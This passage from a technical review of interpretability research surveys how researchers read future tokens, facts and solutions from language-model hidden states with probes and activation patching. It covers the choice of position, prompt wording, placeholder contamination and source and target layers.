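The original study covers one model, English text and at most four tokens. Several groups have since tried other models, mostly with linear probes. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) trained probes on layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. It compared the base model with a version trained further on human feedback. The probes were more accurate on the further-trained model's own output, partly because that model writes more predictable text. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on how predictable the text is, as well as on how much the model represents in advance.

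At longer distances, the results for ordinary text are mostly negative. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on model completions of 1,000 Pile excerpts and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer did no better than a baseline that uses only word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed the last layer while models wrote out step-by-step reasoning, also up to eight tokens ahead, and found only limited foresight.

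How much of the coming text can be read also depends on the type of task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's processing of a prompt shares with the final-layer states of the tokens it later generates. The shared information fell off quickly for text produced by a formal grammar, where each token depends mainly on its neighbours, but stayed high for path finding, where an early step can determine a later one. Broad properties of a response may also be readable earlier than its exact words. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which a model's states on the prompt predicted the length of the response and characters' choices in a story.

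The negative results come from linear probes, so they don't rule out that the model's own layers could decode more. On GPT-J, linear maps extracted much less than patching did.

In *ParaScopes*, the strongest later test that uses patching, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the next paragraph a model represents at the blank line before it. They saved Llama 3.2 3B's states for the blank-line token at every layer. They then ran the model on a prompt that contained only a start-of-text marker and a blank line, replaced all the states of that blank line with the saved ones, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. This method involves no training, and unlike Pal and colleagues, they gave the model none of the true continuation. For comparison, they trained a linear map from the model's states to the vector that a separate text autoencoder uses to represent a whole paragraph.

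The study's main strength is its baselines. The model writes from the blank prompt with nothing inserted, from the full original context, and from the blank prompt followed by the first one, five or ten tokens of the true paragraph. The revealed tokens give a scale for the information in the states. On a measure of similarity in meaning to the original paragraph, the blank prompt scored 0.20, the patched states 0.43, five revealed tokens 0.50, the trained map 0.55 and the full context 0.82. By this measure, patching in the blank-line states without training helped slightly less than revealing five tokens, and using the trained map helped slightly more.

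Pochinkov and colleagues also used another language model to grade the results. By its grades, 43% of the patched continuations were at least in a related field to the original paragraph, against 4% for the blank prompt and 76% for the trained map. But 15% of the patched continuations shared some supporting facts with the original, compared with 3% for the trained map and 17% for five revealed tokens. In the examples the researchers read, patching either missed the subject completely or came quite close.

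Some of this information may come from the request itself. The prompts specified a title and a list of topics, and the blank-line token can attend to both, so its states could contain the next topic simply because the user mentioned it. Whatever the source, a second experiment suggests that the states contain little about the second paragraph until the first one ends. In Gemma 2 9B, on 20 pairs of topics, the patched text's similarity to the second paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 for tokens before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it.

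### Does the model prepare for later tokens?

A model trained only to predict the next token might carry information about later tokens for two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is useless there but will help later. Training can encourage this because later positions attend to earlier states, so training on an error at a later position also adjusts how the model computes those earlier states. In the breadcrumbs account, whatever helps the model predict "New" also happens to help it predict "York", without any special preparation.

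To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which the training signal from later positions can't reach earlier ones. If such a model does nearly as well as a normal one, pre-caching can't matter much. They first used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model usually copies a random number, but at random steps it has to output the sum of a sine function over the previous ten numbers. When 30% of steps required the sum, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. The normal model had computed each sine in advance. On ordinary language, the gap between normal and myopic models was small for GPT-2, which is evidence for breadcrumbs, but larger for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. GPT-J is about twice the size of that Pythia model, so its states may well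 contain some of both.

Even when a later token can be read from a hidden state, the model may not use that information in its normal run. In the Madison Square Garden example, once GPT-J has produced "New", it can attend to "Madison Square Garden" again and work out "York" from there. Pal and colleagues' transplant shows that the state of "in" can lead to "York" in another text, but not that GPT-J uses that state to produce "York" in the original.

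Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, test directly whether a model uses what its hidden states encode about later tokens. They split the output of the model's MLP blocks into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a vector as a sum of a few recognisable parts. A feature counts as planning for a later token if decoding it with the logit lens gives that token, and if suppressing it early removes that token from the output and also changes the next token and at least one token in between.

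Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" makes the line end in "habit" instead. Gemma 2 2B also completed the rhyme, with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no feature that passed both tests. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the end of the line. Gemma 2 2B did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, a feature for the "1" that selects this element was active several tokens earlier. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket too soon, and the resulting code failed its tests.

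## Which token's hidden state should be read?

A text of a hundred tokens has a hundred hidden states at every layer. Pal and colleagues were interested in the upcoming text, so the obvious choice was to read the hidden state of the last token before it. Their accuracy also varied with the type of that token. The best position is less obvious if the question is who a sentence is about, or what happened to an object in a story.

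### What a position can contain

Attention only moves information forward, so a token's hidden state can't contain anything from later tokens. For example, if each word in "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891." is one token, the state of "Marie" can represent a common first name and guesses about what follows, but nothing yet identifies the physicist. The state of "Curie" can draw on both names and identify her. A readout from it might mention her Nobel Prizes, which the model learned about in training, but the state can't draw on the later words about her move to Paris. The state of the full stop can draw on the whole sentence, but the model uses that state to predict how the next sentence begins, so its readout might be a summary, or a likely next word such as "She", instead of a description of Curie.

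The contents of a token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ depend on what the attention heads have moved there by that layer. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), models tend to assemble a name at its last token, and that token's state then seems to lose information about the separate tokens in the name. Information also gathers at the last token of a prompt, since whatever the next output needs has to arrive there at some layer.

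### Where the main studies read

Most studies of decoding by patching have used one of these two positions.

| Study | What it tries to read | Source position |
|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, attributes | A fact about a subject, such as its largest city | Last token of the subject, inside a sentence |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, descriptions | Who or what a name refers to | Last token of the name, with no other text |
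| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, two-step questions | The answer to the first step | Last token of the phrase that describes it |
| Chen and colleagues | What a story has done to an object | Last mention of the object |
| Pal and colleagues | The next few tokens | Last token of the text |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | The next paragraph | The blank line before it |

A prompt doesn't always name its subject. One of the two-step questions, for example, asks for the current CEO of "the company that created Visual Basic Script". No token in this phrase names Microsoft, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state of its last token, the only one whose state can contain information from the whole phrase, and inserted it after "The current CEO of".

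### How much context moves with the state

A hidden state patched into an inspection prompt carries only the source-text context that attention had added to it by the source layer. Whether that is enough depends on whether the question is about what the model knows about a subject or what a particular text says about it.

The attribute experiment of Ghandeharioun and colleagues tests for the model's general knowledge about a subject. For each subject, they sampled five sentences that mention it from Wikipedia text and read the hidden state of the subject's last token in each. A sentence about the United States needn't mention New York City, so a readout that includes the city's name has to rely on the model's general knowledge. The experiment shows that this knowledge is often accessible from the state whatever the surrounding sentence, but it gives little evidence of how much information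 about the sentence the state carries.

Chen and colleagues tested what the hidden state carries from the text. They used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games, to produce short accounts of actions and objects. In each of 3,400 test cases, they took the hidden state at an object's last mention, inserted it into a prompt to Llama 2 70B Chat that offered two possible conditions of the object, and asked the model to choose. It chose correctly in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the source layer, compared with 50% by chance. Later source layers gave better results, which makes sense if attention keeps adding context from layer to layer.

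The state at an object's last mention therefore contains much of the story, but not all of it. Some errors may come from the choice of position. If the story ends with "The chest is open", "open" comes after "chest", so the state at "chest" can contain this fact only if something earlier implied it. Chen and colleagues compared their method with linear probes trained on the same states, so the comparison can't show whether a later position would have worked better.

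The readout can also omit context that the state contains. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Gong and colleagues that familiar associations can override the context in a patched state. For example, the readout for a text about a blue banana might describe the banana as yellow.

### Reading states from a written-out solution

All of these studies fix the position in advance. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, instead tried every position in the model's own chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

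For each question, Mehrafarin and colleagues asked the model for step-by-step reasoning in the source run and for only the final number in the second run. They took the hidden state of one token in the reasoning chain and inserted it, unchanged and at the same layer, at the last position of the second run's prompt. They then checked whether the last number in the model's reply was correct. They repeated this for every token in the chain, at every second layer and the last layer.

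Unlike the usual inspection prompt, the prompt in this second run also contains the question. Later tokens can attend to the question directly, so the inserted state doesn't have to encode it. Success therefore shows that the state leads the model to the right answer when the question is available, which is a weaker result than decoding the answer from the state alone.

The table gives the main results in percent. From the fourth row down, each figure is the share of a group's patches that led to the correct answer, calculated for each question and then averaged.

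| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written steps | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Accuracy with a direct answer | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Questions where at least one patch succeeded | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Patches at early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Patches at middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Patches at late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| Patches from the first quarter of the chain | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Patches from the last quarter of the chain | 22.0 | 23.2 |
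| Patches from verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Patches from people and objects in the problem | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Patches from numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2 | 11.5 |

The figures of 99.5% and 99.7% count a question as solved if any one patch succeeded. A chain on Llama has about 170 tokens, so each question gets well over 2,500 attempts. If each attempt independently had a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one would succeed on more than 90% of questions. The share of patches that succeed is more informative, and for a single position and layer it is usually between a fifth and a third.

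Llama's written answer was wrong for 211 questions. For all but six, patching in at least one state from the failed chain produced the correct answer, although on average only 12.6% of the patches did. In pairs of one correct and one wrong chain, the correct chain had the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a chain can contain the information needed to solve a problem even when its written answer is wrong.

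### What the patch transfers

Inserting any vector at the last position disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone might be enough to break its habit of answering with a bare number. To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions on Llama and turned each state $h$ partly towards a random direction, keeping its length:

$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h\rVert\left(\alpha\,\hat{h} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\hat{u}\right).$$

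Here $\hat{h}$ is the state's own direction, $\hat{u}$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original. The state is unchanged at $\alpha = 1$ and keeps only its length at $\alpha = 0$. The share of patches that still succeeded was 82.5% at a similarity of 0.75, 67.0% at 0.5, 33.3% at 0.25, and 20.7% with a fully random direction. Disturbance alone can thus account for about a fifth of the successes, and the rest depend on the state's direction.

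The control doesn't show what that direction contributes. It might carry part of the solution to this particular problem, or it might lead the model to write out its working, which the direct-answer prompt forbids. The replies offer some support for the second explanation. Patched runs of Llama were right 62.5% of the time when they wrote out full reasoning. When they gave only a final answer, they were right 10.8% of the time, barely above the 8.7% without any patch, so the states rarely supply the answer.

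Patches at the last layer support the same conclusion. As with the logit lens, a patch there can affect only the first token of the reply, yet Qwen's success rate was highest there, at 35.3%. In one example from Llama, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The chain gave his profit as $120,000. A last-layer patch labelled "increases" then produced a reply that began "increases the value of the house to $200,000" and reached the correct $70,000. The patch can only have made "increases" the first word, and the model worked out the rest from the question. Typing that word at the start of the reply should have had the same effect.

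The example also suggests that the labels refer to the token a state led the model to write, not the token the state belongs to. If so, "patches from verbs" are patches from the position just before a verb. The differences between types of token would be easy to explain, since a reply that starts with a verb tends to continue as an explanation, while one that starts with a number tends to stop. Consistent with this, between 69% and 81% of the patches from number tokens produced only a final answer.

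Mehrafarin and colleagues counter that the form of the reply isn't the whole explanation, because even among patches that led to full reasoning, those from number tokens succeeded much less often than those from verbs. The advantage of early positions fits either explanation. When the reply could be long, the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter of the chain solved 80% of the questions on Llama, compared with at most 24% for any combination in the other quarters. That 80% is close to the 84.6% the model reaches by writing out its steps normally. The model had done little or none of the calculation by that point. Inserting states from a chain about a different problem would help to separate the two explanations.

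### Can a probe predict which states will work?

Trying thousands of patches per question takes a lot of compute and requires knowing the answer. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), tested whether a linear probe can predict from a state alone whether patching it will succeed. The paper used the same two models and extended the experiment to 9,120 questions across 25 tasks: GSM8K, the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include logic puzzles, dates, spatial reasoning and film recommendations. To save compute, it patched only three late layers.

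They called a state "recovering" if patching it produced the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of the states were recovering on Llama and 28% on Qwen. On Llama, the share ranged from 4% for a geometric shapes task to 47% for Boolean expressions. They then trained one probe per task and layer and tested each on questions not used in training.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, so chance is 0.5. AUROC averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen over the 25 tasks. The weakest probe, for causal judgement questions on Qwen, scored 0.52.

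Because early positions succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. These controls scored about 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result. Probes trained on one task also beat chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs for each model, but their average score was much lower (0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen). Transfer to and from arithmetic was especially weak on Llama.

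It isn't clear what the probes detect, because a patch also counted as failed if the reply contained no answer. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by recognising states that lead to unfinished or meaningless text. That would help in choosing a position, but it would reveal less about whether the state contains a solution.

### Reading several positions

A single state can lack content that the model stores at other positions. If a text says that a red box is in the kitchen and a blue one is in the garage, the state of "garage" may carry only the second fact. An empty readout at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent something. The GSM8K experiment shows this, because its best patch was more successful than a typical one. Researchers can read every position separately, as the Future Lens visualisation does, but this doesn't combine information spread over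 several states. SelfIE's five placeholders don't combine states either, because they all receive the same vector.

Mehrafarin and Konstas did combine states from different tokens, by averaging. For each question, they calculated the mean $c^+$ of the recovering states and the mean $c^-$ of the failed states in its chain, and formed a direction

$$d \propto c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}.$$

They then turned the last state of the direct-answer prompt once, before the model wrote anything, so that it pointed along $d$. Over the 25 tasks, Llama's accuracy was 85%, compared with 46% for direct answers and 69% for written chains. For Qwen the figures were 86%, 52% and 77%. Replies averaged 19 tokens, about a tenth the length of a chain. Using $c^+$ alone gave 80% for Llama and 82% for Qwen, and using $c^-$ alone gave 9% and 16%.

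Nobody could obtain these accuracies on new questions, because sorting the states into recovering and failed requires the correct answer. This probably matters most for yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks. If a few late-layer states lead the model to answer "True" and the answer key says "True", their average is likely to lead to "True" as well. On Boolean expressions, Llama reached 100% with replies of about three tokens, compared with 58% for its direct answers and 84% for its written chains. Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that they need the answer key, and report that a model trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt did no better than direct answering.

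Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task gave no overall gain either, with accuracy at 46% on Llama and 50% on Qwen. It helped only on the two tasks that require written calculation, raising Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic. On these tasks, part of the effect seems to be a general push towards writing out the steps. The larger gains from each question's own direction must come from something specific to the question, which may include its answer.

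Changing the state at more positions in the second run lowered accuracy. When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned the state towards $c^+$ at every generated token, instead of once at the start, the best accuracy was 53% on Llama and 59% on Qwen. A full turn at every token gave 6% on both models. After one change at the start, the model can still compute the rest itself, but repeating the change overwrites each new state with the same content.

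*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) more directly compares reading one state with reading several, using Llama 3 and Ministral models. It tests Patchscopes, which inserts one token's state, against LIT, which trains a model to interpret several states at once. Patchscopes had an attempt at every target layer, while LIT had only one attempt. Neither did better than a baseline with no access to the states of the model under study. The test questions could evidently be answered without any hidden state, and the two methods also differ in training, so the result doesn't show how much reading several positions would add.

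## How should the inspection prompt be worded?

After choosing a hidden state, researchers must choose the prompt to insert it into. The same vector can lead a model to name a word, describe a person, finish a sentence or summarise a message, depending on the words around the placeholder.

### Four kinds of prompt

Most studies use one of the following kinds of prompt, in which "?", "x" and "[X]" are the placeholders.

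| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model tends to do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; ?" | Copy | Which token does the state stand for? |
| Few-shot description | "Syria: Country in the Middle East, ... x" | Describe | Who or what is this? |
| Relational template | "The largest city in x" | Complete | What is one particular fact about it? |
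| Instruction | "[X] Please repeat the previous message" | Repeat or summarise | What would the state say if it were a message? |

A repetition prompt contains only the pattern, so it suits questions about single tokens. Copying probably isn't the only reason it works. A model that followed the pattern exactly would output an arrow after the placeholder, and only then the copy. But in the next-token experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the first token after the placeholder with the model's own prediction, and the prompt still did well.

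A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples. To elicit descriptions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues picked three random subjects, Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and gave each a short description from Wikipedia. A model that continues this list will write a colon after the placeholder and then a description in the same encyclopedic style.

The format also has side effects. Because the prompt ends at the placeholder, nothing shows the model that the name is complete, so it sometimes extends the name. In Vicuna 13B, inserting the layer-1 state of "Smith" from "Will Smith" produced a readout that began with "sonian" and described the museum in Washington. The layer-1 state of "Victoria" from "Queen Victoria" led to the lingerie company Victoria's Secret. A colon after the placeholder would have ruled out such continuations, though they also reflect how little context the states contain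 after one layer, since both names led to the right person by layer 3. In Pythia 12B, the layer-10 readout for "George Washington" was a list of four presidents, which seems to come from the list format of the prompt.

A relational template is an unfinished sentence whose ending is the fact the researcher wants. Models learn to finish such sentences from their training text. The wording has to name the relation, so researchers need a separate prompt for each fact and have to know in advance what to look for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also describe versions with solved examples before the question. A model may keep writing examples after it answers, so the team cut off the readout where the pattern reappeared.

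Instructions rely on chat models' training in following requests. Chen and colleagues also write the opening of the model's reply, which they vary to change the question. Their standard opening introduces a summary. When they know what type of thing they are looking for, the reply begins "Sure, the [category] mentioned in the message is:". *Superscopes*, a 2025 extension of the method, gives "The meaning of X is:" as a simple example. This wording leaves the model as free as a request for a summary does, although it resembles a relational template.

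Narrow questions are easier to score, but they supply more of the answer. In the text-game experiment, the opening of the reply named the object and its two possible conditions, so the inserted state only had to indicate which condition was correct. Chen and colleagues therefore balanced their data so that a linear probe given just the object or just the story could do no better than chance. A request for a summary reveals much less of the answer, but a summary is hard to mark as right or wrong.

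### How much the wording changes the result

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the choice of examples can matter very little within one format. They compared five random series of repeated tokens, all with the same arrows and semicolons, so this test doesn't measure the effect of changing the format.

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two prompt formats on four chat models. Their source texts give a noun an attribute that the model doesn't expect, such as purple for broccoli. They inserted the noun's hidden states into one of two prompts. The two-option prompt is a question like "The color of x is green or purple?", which they asked with the options in both orders. The few-shot prompt lists other nouns with their unexpected attributes and ends with "the color of x is". Besides colour, they tested gender, culture (a person's country or religion) and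 age (whether people in an occupation are young or old).

The table shows how often the readout gave the attribute from the source text, in percent. The figure for the two-option prompt comes first, then the one for the few-shot prompt.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 37 / 5 | 39 / 14 | 23 / 11 | 48 / 18 |
| Gender | 24 / 35 | 3 / 7 | 0 / 12 | 35 / 26 |
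| Culture | 37 / 11 | 36 / 0 | 10 / 15 | 46 / 9 |
| Age | 50 / 56 | 50 / 0 | 67 / 17 | 57 / 39 |

All the scores are low because Gong and colleagues deliberately made the test cases hard, keeping only nouns for which the model has a strong expectation of its own. The two-option prompt scored higher in 11 of the 16 comparisons. They attribute this to the prompt restricting the answer to two words, whereas the few-shot prompt lets the model name any colour or country. They say the difference is smaller for gender and age, where few answers are possible. This is only partly true, since Llama 3 8B fell from 67% to 17% on age and Llama 3.2 1B fell from 50% to 0%.

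A higher score here doesn't mean the wording brings out more of what the state contains. Guessing between two options is right half the time, while guessing at an open question is rarely right. Qwen's 48% on colour is no better than guessing, so its 18% on the open version may be stronger evidence that the state carries the colour. The two scores of exactly 50% on age are also suspicious, because a model that always chose the first option, whatever the inserted state, would score 50% once the researchers averaged over both orders.

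Gong and colleagues also tried three additions to the prompt that direct the model to rely only on the information in the context. With the two-option prompt, the additions raised the score in 28 of the 48 combinations of addition, model and task, lowered it in 17 and left it unchanged in 3. On gender, two of the additions raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0% to 50%, while the same kind of guidance reduced Qwen's from 35% to between 2% and 9%. No single addition was best across tasks, so one chosen for its results on colour might not help on age.

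*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites 2026 work by Singh and colleagues on introspection tasks, which use inserted vectors to test whether models can report changes to their own hidden states. These results also depended on the wording of the prompt, and it was hard to distinguish the effects of an inserted vector from those of a change to the text.

### When the model doesn't follow the instruction

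An instruction prompt can fail because the model doesn't follow the instruction, even if the hidden state contains the answer. When Chen and colleagues repeated their text-game test on Llama 2 Chat, the readout was neither of the two permitted conditions in 27.17% of cases on the 7B model, 17.68% on the 13B model and 3.84% on the 70B model.

These readouts count as wrong, so they lower the smaller models' scores regardless of what the states contain. If every model picked the right condition 75% of the time when it followed the instruction, the 7B model would score about 55% overall and the 70B model about 72%, although their states would be equally informative. Chance accuracy also falls, to about 36% instead of 50% for a 7B model that guesses whenever it follows the instruction.

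When Chen and colleagues excluded the readouts that broke the rule, the 7B and 13B models did about as well as the 70B model. They conclude that small models' states are just as readable and that these models are worse at following instructions. That is the most likely explanation, but excluding these readouts may also have removed the hardest cases. If a model tends to break the rule when the inserted state is unclear, the remaining cases are easier than average, especially for the small models, which had more readouts excluded.

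These failure rates are a practical reason to use a repetition, description or template prompt on a small model, or on one such as GPT-J that wasn't trained to follow instructions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected that instructions might bring out more complex information than examples do, but left the comparison for later work. The results from *Faithful-Patchscopes* don't show whether this is true, because they come from questions with two options rather than open instructions.

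### Learning part of the prompt

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* suggests how much an ordinary prompt leaves out. It uses a single question about the placeholder's meaning and trains only the mapping function $f(h) = \alpha h + b$. The vector $b$ is the same for every state, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Instead, it acts like a fixed part of the inspection prompt located at the placeholder's position.

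The study measured how well Llama 3.1 8B predicted the correct labels for vectors held out of training. The loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the label's tokens, was 4.83 with no mapping, 4.54 with a learned $\alpha$ alone and 1.79 with both $\alpha$ and $b$. The model gave a typical label token a probability of about 17% with both, up from about 0.8% with no mapping. The vector $b$ accounts for roughly 85% of the gain from the best mapping in the comparison.

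Much of $b$'s effect is to set the form of the answer. With a vector of zeros in place of a hidden state, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. When the researchers trained on labels in capital letters, the readouts were also in capitals and still accurate. Without $b$, the same question tended to produce something like a dictionary entry. For example, one untrained readout for a feature that responds to event-handling code was about a small hill or mound of earth.

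Some of the fall in loss therefore reflects a better match in style. But the vector $b$ also seems to help with content. In a test on Wikipedia topics, the readout's best match was the right topic in 1.3% of cases without training and in 79.4% with $\alpha$ and $b$. The untrained method already had six attempts with the patched vector at different sizes, so $b$ probably explains most of the difference.

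*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests why untrained prompts might fall so far short. Nobody trained the model to turn hidden states into text, so an inserted vector can put it into a condition unlike any in its training, and some of the content may be distorted or lost. A trained vector could help by making that condition more like those in its training. The learned prompts that Pal and colleagues used on GPT-J, which were more than twice as accurate as fixed phrases, may have worked in the same way.

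A hidden state from ordinary text can represent several things at once, and the question determines which one the readout describes. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* therefore suggests training on many different questions.

### Placeholder contamination

The readout can describe the placeholder itself. In the description experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each state at the layer it came from. For "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna 13B, the readouts from layers 5 and 6 described a socialite and television personality. From layer 7 onwards, they described the placeholder letter "x", and the layer-10 readout was "x is a placeholder".

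The patch at layer 7 replaces only the state that "x" has after that layer. The first token of the readout, a colon, is predicted from the patched position. The model then processes this colon as a new token, starting from its embedding. In layers 1 to 7, the colon's attention heads can find only the unmodified states of the letter x at the placeholder's position. Information about Paris Hilton becomes available there only from layer 8. By then, the colon's state may already represent the start of a definition of x, as in mathematics or programming. A later patch leaves more layers in which this can happen. In this case, contamination from the placeholder overrode the patched state even though 33 of Vicuna's 40 layers ran after the patch.

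The average similarity between readouts and Wikipedia descriptions rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tentatively attribute the fall to contamination from the inspection prompt. The average can't establish this, because the source layer changed along with the target layer and the states themselves may have become harder to read. Readouts that mention a variable or a placeholder are better evidence, because nothing in the source prompt mentions either, so that content must come from the inspection prompt.

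Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose their published examples as illustrations, so it is unclear how common the problem is. The examples for Vicuna 13B cover six names, but only four of them go up to layer 10, and three of those four show contamination. For "James Bond", the readout mixed the two sources and described a variable representing the number of a film in the series. For "Queen Victoria", the description was correct up to layer 10. In Pythia 12B, the four names with examples up to layer 10 showed no contamination. The difference between the models remains unexplained.

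The Patchscopes paper points out that when the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, contamination affects only readouts longer than one token. In a prompt such as "The meaning of X is:", the tokens after the placeholder attend to its early states before the model generates anything, so even the first token of the readout can be wrong.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest a different placeholder as one remedy. The letter x seems a poor choice because it has a well-known meaning that a model can describe. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) has the closest test, using a trained mapping to replace a prompt with an inserted vector. Accuracy on toy tasks varied little between placeholders, as long as the token was neutral and was always tokenized the same way. The insertion position mattered more, and accuracy fell as it moved away from the placeholder in either direction.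 These results may not carry over to untrained readouts, because a trained mapping can learn to compensate for whatever the placeholder contributes.

Inspection prompts commonly repeat the placeholder. Chen and colleagues use five copies, and Gong and colleagues use one copy for each token in the noun, so that each copy receives the state of one token. Repetition gives later tokens more positions from which to read the inserted content, but it doesn't remove the source of the contamination, because every copy has its own unmodified early states. Neither group reports a comparison with a single placeholder, and Gong and colleagues say they repeated it for ease of implementation.

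Patching every layer removes the original token's states, so later tokens can't attend to them. Pochinkov and colleagues did this with a blank line. The readout then comes from all the layers together, so it can't show what the state at any one layer contains.

The number of layers with unmodified states also depends on where the vector goes in. SelfIE inserts it at layer 3, so the model can attend to the original placeholder in only three layers. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* replaces the placeholder's embedding, so no layer processes the original token. A state from the middle of the network then enters where the model normally holds the embedding of a single token.

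## Which layer should the state come from, and which should it go into?

Researchers have to choose both the source layer $\ell$ and the target layer $\ell^*$. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers and therefore 1,600 possible pairs. Most studies avoid searching them all by either inserting each state at the layer it came from ($\ell^* = \ell$) or inserting every state at the same early layer.

### Same layer or early layer

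Pal and colleagues used the same-layer rule in Future Lens, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to recover next tokens and to describe names. The rule is still common, for example in the chain-of-thought experiments of Mehrafarin and Konstas. The main argument for it is that the next layer receives the kind of input it normally processes, so patching can work even if layers represent information differently.

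The rule's drawback is that a state from a late layer has few layers left in which to affect the readout. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, a state from layer 20 has 60 left, while a state from layer 75 has only five. Late insertion also increases the risk of placeholder contamination.

Chen and colleagues insert every state at layer 3, so 77 layers process it regardless of its source layer. LIT, the trained method tested in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, inserts its states at the first layer. Early insertion matters most when several tokens follow the placeholder, as in SelfIE's prompt, because the vector's content has to reach those tokens first. Using the same early layer for every state also gives them all the same later processing, which makes source layers easier to compare. However, a late state inserted at layer 3 goes through most of the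 layers twice, and the first layer to process it again normally receives a vector that only three layers have updated.

### Do all layers use the same format?

Early insertion relies on the hypothesis of Chen and colleagues that all layers share a common representation in the residual stream. If they do, a layer should be able to process a state from another depth. Models breaking down when given states from other depths would be evidence against the hypothesis, as would readouts that got steadily worse as the gap between source and target layers grew, with everything else held constant.

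*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested how well models work when layers receive states from the wrong depth, by skipping layers and by swapping neighbouring ones. Performance held up well when the middle layers were changed, but skipping early layers was catastrophic. The paper concludes that the middle layers share a representation space that the first and last few layers don't. Larger models had proportionally more early layers.

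These results support moving a state from layer 50 to layer 30, but layer 3 of an 80-layer model probably belongs to the early group. SelfIE could still work there because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an inserted vector may reach middle layers that can process it without having changed much. This is especially likely if the vector is longer than the states the early layers normally receive.

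An experiment on audio-language models, which take sound as well as text as input, is a possible counterexample. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) used ordinary activation patching, without an inspection prompt. It took a state from a run the model had answered correctly and inserted it at the last token of a run where the model had failed. Inserting the state eight layers below its source layer raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points in either of the two models. The paper infers that the relevant information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. But the inserted vector brought its information with it, so a lack of information in the lower layers doesn't explain the small gain. Those layers may have been unable to process the vector, or attention to the failed run's context may have overwritten it.

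Depth also seemed to matter when Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched states from a smaller model into a larger one. Pairs of layers at about the same depth tended to give the best next-token predictions, even though they had trained affine maps between the layers. These maps evidently don't remove every difference between depths. The evidence is consistent with layers in the middle of the network sharing roughly the same format, and layers at the two ends sharing it less.

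### Layer maps for facts about a subject

In the attribute experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every combination of source and target layer instead of following either rule. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and so 784 pairs. For each pair, they inserted the state of a subject such as "United States" into a prompt such as "The largest city in x" and checked whether the next 20 tokens contained the right answer. Success was highest when both layers were early to middle ones.

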